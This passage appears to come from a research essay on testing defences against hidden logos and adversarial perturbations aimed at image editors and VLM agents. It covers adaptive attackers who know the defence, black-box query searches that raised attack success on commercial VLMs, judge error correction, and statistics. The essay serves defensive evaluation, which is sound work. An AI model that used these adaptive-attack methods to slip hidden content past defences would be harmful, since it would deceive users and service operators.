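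The easiest adaptive attack may be selection. A dishonest service could generate several candidate pictures for each user, run each through its own copy of the defence and an editor, and deliver one whose edited version still shows the logo. If 12.6% of pictures get through, as the earlier estimate for Gemini implies, and each candidate is an independent attempt, ten candidates would include at least one success 74% of the time. The real advantage could be far smaller, because the service has to guess the user's next request and because a second run of the inpainting model may give a different result. Repeating the defence and the edit on the pictures that got through once would show whether the logo survives consistently or survived by chance.

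## Designing a fair test of a defence

Nobody seems to have published a full test of a defence against hidden logos, but existing studies supply nearly all the parts. Sun and colleagues provide the attack, the prompts and an automatic judge. Zhao and colleagues compared defended edits with a reference edit of the clean image. Lin and colleagues matched defences by how much they degraded results on clean inputs, scored each against the attack that hurt it most, and included attackers who knew the defence. Chen and colleagues set a stated limit on their attacker's queries. Recent papers on automatic judges explain how to correct for their mistakes. None of this work includes a second undefended edit of every clean image, which would measure the editor's randomness.

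### Which edits to make

The tester generates 600 pictures with plain backgrounds, 100 for each of six logos, and saves a copy of each before adding the logo at an offset of 2. This gives every attacked picture an exactly matching clean version, which wouldn't be possible with pictures from a poisoned model. Each editing instruction suits the logo, such as adding a handbag to a portrait. The tester runs the editor on both versions with and without the defence, and runs the undefended clean version twice.

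| Edits | Compared with | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, undefended | The same, second run | How much does the editor vary by itself? |
| Attacked, undefended | Clean, undefended | Does the attack work on this editor? |
| Attacked, defended | Attacked, undefended | How many logos does the defence stop? |
| Clean, defended | Clean, undefended | How much does the defence change ordinary edits? |
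| Attacked, defended | Clean, defended | What does the attack still achieve? |

A fair test also applies the defence to clean pictures. After repainting, an estimated 12.6% of Gemini's edits still showed the logo, but the inpainting model might have painted some of those logos without any hint. If defended clean pictures showed the logo in 10% of edits, the attack would account for only 2.6 percentage points, and the defence would need a different inpainting model rather than a better mask.

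Testing a defence requires an attack that works when no defence is in place. On a newer editor that draws the logo in 5% of attacked pictures and 3% of clean ones, even a perfect defence could lower the rate by only two percentage points, and 600 pictures are too few to measure so small a difference reliably.

Repainting also does the least harm on plain backgrounds, so the tester needs another set of clean pictures that resemble real uploads, including busy photographs, products and labels with small print. Testing these with instructions unrelated to any logo shows how much the defence would degrade edits for most users.

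### Comparing defences that do equal damage

The tester should set the defences so that they all degrade results on clean inputs by about the same amount, as Lin and colleagues did. For an editor, that degradation is the excess damage to clean edits, along with any fall in the share of edits that contain the requested object.

Zhao and colleagues didn't match their purifiers this way. They tested JPEG at only one setting, which scored 2.65 dB higher than EditorClean on clean images. A stronger setting might have removed more of the perturbation while still preserving clean images as well as EditorClean did.

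Matching at a single point can also go wrong by chance. Lin and colleagues found that JPEG lowered clean accuracy by 3.5 points at quality 90, 4.0 at quality 75 and 3.0 at quality 60. Stronger compression is unlikely to do less damage, so the smaller drop at 60 is probably noise, but it determined which setting they compared with DC-4. Without it, they would have chosen quality 95 under their rule, which kept 31.7% robust accuracy instead of 40.0%. The noise favoured JPEG, so their conclusion stands, but it could have changed the winner in a closer comparison.

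A better approach is to run each defence at several strengths and plot attack success against edit fidelity. Lin and colleagues used JPEG qualities from 95 down to 10, colour depths from 7 bits down to 2, and noise from 1 to 32 levels. These ranges are reasonable for an editor too. The plot should also include resizing, uniform diffusion purification and the simple gradient fill for masked backgrounds. Repainting has no strength setting, but the tester can vary how smooth a surface must be before the defence repaints it.

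The chart should also include doing nothing, because a service can mix any two options by choosing between them at random for each upload. Suppose the attack succeeds in 52% of cases without a defence, and repainting cuts this to 12% at an average damage of 0.10. Repainting a random half of uploads would then give 32% at an average damage of 0.05. A JPEG setting that does the same damage is worth using only if it brings attack success below 32%.

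### The worst attack on each picture

An attacker uses whichever version of the hidden content works best, so averaging a defence's results over several versions understates the risk. For the hidden logo, the tester could make eight versions of each picture, covering every combination of lighter or darker than the surroundings, large or small, and on the wall or on a coat.

Lin and colleagues' results on shop pages show why a fair test needs varied attacks. Without a defence, their five low-frequency perturbations succeeded on 41 of 60 pages and their three hardened ones on 37. After ordinary website processing, the low-frequency group succeeded on 2 pages and the hardened group on 31. A tester who used only the low-frequency group would have concluded that shrinking and compressing a photo stops the attack.

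Taking the worst of several random results has a cost, though. If an editor draws the logo unprompted in 2.7% of edits, eight independent edits of a clean picture will include at least one logo 20% of the time:

$$1-(1-0.027)^8 \approx 0.20$$

The tester can avoid counting this luck as an attack by picking the worst version from one set of edits and measuring its success on new ones. Lin and colleagues similarly scored their adaptive attacks on fresh noise. When they rescored three diffusion purifiers with 32 new draws, accuracy changed by at most 2.6 points.

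### Three attackers

An attacker who does not know about the defence repeats the published attack. Testing against this attack gives a figure comparable with earlier work, and a defence that fails needs no further testing.

An attacker who knows the defence has a copy of it and an open editor to practise on. This attacker would try the changes of placement, texture and selection already described against repainting, and would compute gradients through the whole chain against diffusion purification. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a widely used checklist, recommends reporting every attack with its settings and number of iterations, and recommends a short table of varied, carefully tuned attacks over a long one. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes how AutoAttack became popular because it meets part of this advice with fixed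 settings, a mix of attacks and automatic convergence checks. But AutoAttack needs a classifier's scores, so it can't be used on an editor, and its fixed settings can't replace an attack adapted to a particular defence.

Some simple checks reveal a broken attack. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) applied such checks to Sabre, a published defence against adversarial examples. In Sabre's original evaluation, 100 steps of an attack left the model more accurate than a single step of a simpler one, a sign that the longer attack wasn't working. The evaluation also lacked an adaptive attack, a gradient-free attack and a test with random noise of the same size. Correcting one line of code was enough to break the defence.

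For the logo, the equivalent of the noise test is to scatter the logo's pixels at random over the same background, which keeps the pixel error the same but removes the shape. If the editor still draws the brand just as often, something other than the hidden logo is causing it, perhaps the prompt.

The third attacker can only send pictures through the defence to a commercial editor and look at the results. Chen and colleagues allowed 1,600 queries per image, and the attack success rate on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 6% with ready-made attempts to 47% after the full search. Image edits cost more than these queries. At the $8 per million tokens that Sun and colleagues quote for GPT Image 1.5, a 5,000-token edit would cost 4 cents, so 1,600 edits would cost $64 for one picture.

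A budget of 200 queries on each of 100 pictures is more affordable, at $800 on the same assumption. The tester should report the success rate after 25, 50, 100 and 200 queries, then double the budget for every picture that has resisted. If the success rate rises from 30% to 31%, more queries probably wouldn't help much. If it rises from 30% to 40%, the search was still finding new attacks, and the 30% mostly reflects the tester's budget. The tester should confirm every success with new edits here too, because at 2.7% per edit, 100 edits of a clean picture would produce at least one logo 94% of the time.

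### How precise the rates are

For a rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent pictures, the 95% interval is approximately

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Sun and colleagues report a mitigation rate of 87.4%. If that rate is based on 600 pictures, its margin of error is about 2.7 points. For a single logo, with 100 pictures, the margin would be about 6.5 points, so two logos with rates of 84% and 90% might be equally easy to remove.

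The formula fails when no attack succeeds. If no logo appears in 100 trials, it gives an interval of zero width, but a true rate of 3% would still produce that result about 5% of the time, since $0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$. Seeing no successes in 100 trials therefore suggests that the true rate is probably under 3%, which could still mean up to 30,000 logos on a service that handles a million attacked pictures.

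Testing two defences on the same pictures makes the comparison much more precise. Suppose one stops the logo in 540 of 600 pictures and the other in 522, a difference of 3 points. With separate pictures for each defence, the interval on that difference would be about 3.6 points either way, too wide to tell which is better. On the same pictures, their results might differ on only 30, with the first defence succeeding on 24 of those and the second on 6. The interval would then be about 1.8 points either way, and the first defence would be clearly better. Lin and colleagues got the same benefit by resampling their pages 10,000 times and recalculating the difference between defences each time.

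Repeated edits of one picture provide less information than edits of new pictures. If a picture either always or never leads to a logo, six edits of it provide no more information than one. If the correlation between edits of the same picture is 0.5, editing 100 pictures six times each gives 600 results but only about as much information as editing 170 independent pictures once each. A few repeats are still useful because they distinguish a logo that survives reliably from one that got through once.

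These intervals describe new pictures with the same six logos. A defender also wants to know about untested logos, and for that question the sample size is six. If the mitigation rates for the six logos had a standard deviation of 8 points, the interval for the average over all similar logos would be about 8 points either way, however many pictures the tester made with each. Testing 30 logos with 20 pictures each would be far more informative than testing six with 100 each, for the same number of edits.

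### When the judge is wrong

Someone has to decide whether each of these thousands of pictures shows a logo, and in practice a VLM does it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a method for correcting such verdicts, using a calibration set that both people and the judge have labelled. Let $s$ be the share of real logos that the judge detects, $f$ the share of logo-free pictures in which it wrongly reports one, and $\theta$ the true rate. The judge will report a rate of

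$$r = s\,\theta + f\,(1-\theta), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta = \frac{r-f}{s-f}.$$

A judge that looks accurate on the undefended attack can be nearly useless for measuring a good defence. Suppose a judge detects 95% of logos and raises a false alarm on 5% of clean pictures. If 52% of pictures contain the logo without a defence, the judge flags 51.8%. If a defence reduces the true rate to 2%, the judge flags 6.8%, more than three times too many.

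The correction recovers the 2% only if the tester knows $f$ precisely. If the false-alarm rate were 3%, the same 6.8% would imply a true rate of about 4.1%. With 200 labelled logo-free pictures, an estimate of 5% is uncertain by about 3 points either way. Reducing that uncertainty to 1 point takes roughly 1,800 pictures.

It is easier to have people look at every picture the judge flags. If 2% of 600 edits contain a logo, the judge would flag about 41 pictures, of which only about 11 would contain one. People should also check a random sample of the pictures the judge passed, since a judge that misses faint or distorted logos would make any defence look good. The people checking should not know which defence produced a picture, and at least two of them should label each one so that the tester can report how often they agree.

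The low baseline in Sun and colleagues' study suggests that their judge raised few false alarms on ordinary edits. It may raise more on repainted edits, where a smudge or new texture could look like an emblem. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one calibration for several models without justification, and the same caution applies to using one for several defences.

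A judge's errors are most likely to reverse the ranking of two defences when their true rates are close. Suppose repainting leaves a logo in 2% of pictures and diffusion purification leaves one in 3%. The judge detects 95% of these logos, but it also wrongly flags 3% of the logo-free repainted pictures and 1% of the logo-free purified ones. It will report rates of 4.8% for repainting and 3.8% for purification, and so rank purification first even though it leaves more logos.

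A fair test also needs human viewers to check that the logo is invisible, which Sun and colleagues only predicted from a formula. A tester can show volunteers the clean and attacked versions side by side and ask which one contains a logo. Guessing would give between 43% and 57% correct in most sets of 200 answers. A score well above that means the logo is visible.

### New logos, other editors and running costs

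A tester who adjusts a defence's settings on the test pictures will overestimate how well it works. Lin and colleagues kept a separate set of shop pages, with product photos from classes not used in development. The equivalent for the hidden logo is to choose masks, noise levels and prompts using one group of logos, then run the final test once with other logos on new pictures. Some of the new logos should be invented, because an inpainting model can't reproduce those from its training data.

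The test should cover at least one open editor, for gradient-based attacks, and two or more commercial ones, and should report the commercial editors' versions and the test date. For each editor, testers have to choose new settings for the fixed transformations so that they match the defence's performance on clean images. When Lin and colleagues switched to a second VLM, the JPEG setting that matched DC-4 on clean images moved from quality 60 to quality 30, and the matching noise level rose from 8 to 16. Keeping the old settings would have made the fixed transformations look weaker than they were.

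Running time can separate defences that otherwise perform alike. On a shop page, the 200-step version of DC took 45.6 seconds per draw and DC-4 took 1.05 seconds, with nearly the same harm to clean inputs and nearly the same robustness. EditorClean takes a minute per image. Zhao and colleagues measured 3 minutes for GridPure and 12 minutes for IMPRESS, a purifier that repeatedly adjusts an image until an autoencoder reproduces it consistently. IMPRESS was the slowest and often gave worse edits than no purifier.

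A tester should time all the defences on the same hardware, including any repeated draws, and convert the time into a cost per image. If a suitable graphics processor cost $2 an hour, a minute of purification would add about 3 cents, nearly as much as the 4 cents assumed earlier for the edit.

The full test is expensive but affordable. Applying sixteen combinations of defence and strength to 600 clean and 600 attacked pictures takes 19,200 edits, and the three undefended sets add 1,800. At 4 cents each, these 21,000 edits would cost $840 per editor, before the extra logo versions and the adaptive attacks. A tester can save most of this money by trying all the strengths on a small development set and running only the promising ones in full.

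### What published studies tested

Lin and colleagues come closest to this design, but their results include no edited images. Two studies cover image editors. Zhao and colleagues measured the edits carefully but state that they did not try to build the strongest adaptive attack. Sun and colleagues tested repainting but left out most of the comparisons.

| | Sun and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | Lin and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
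|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downstream model | Image editors | Image editors | VLM agent | VLMs |
| Content to remove | Faint logos | Protective perturbations | Optimised perturbations | Written commands |
| Defence tested on clean images | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Clean-edit reference | No | Yes, with a fixed seed | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| JPEG as a rival defence | No | Yes, one setting | Yes, eight settings | Yes, one setting |
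| Matched clean cost | No | No | Yes | No |
| Worst attack per image | No | No | Yes | No |
| Attacker who knows the defence | No | No | Yes | No |
| Check that a longer attack adds little | No | No | For two purifiers | Undefended models only |
| Separate final test set | None reported | Purifiers trained on other images | Yes | None reported |
| Human check of the judge | None reported | No VLM judge | No VLM judge | Exact match for final scores |
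| 95% intervals | No | No | Yes | No |
| Running time of the defence | No | Yes | Yes | No |
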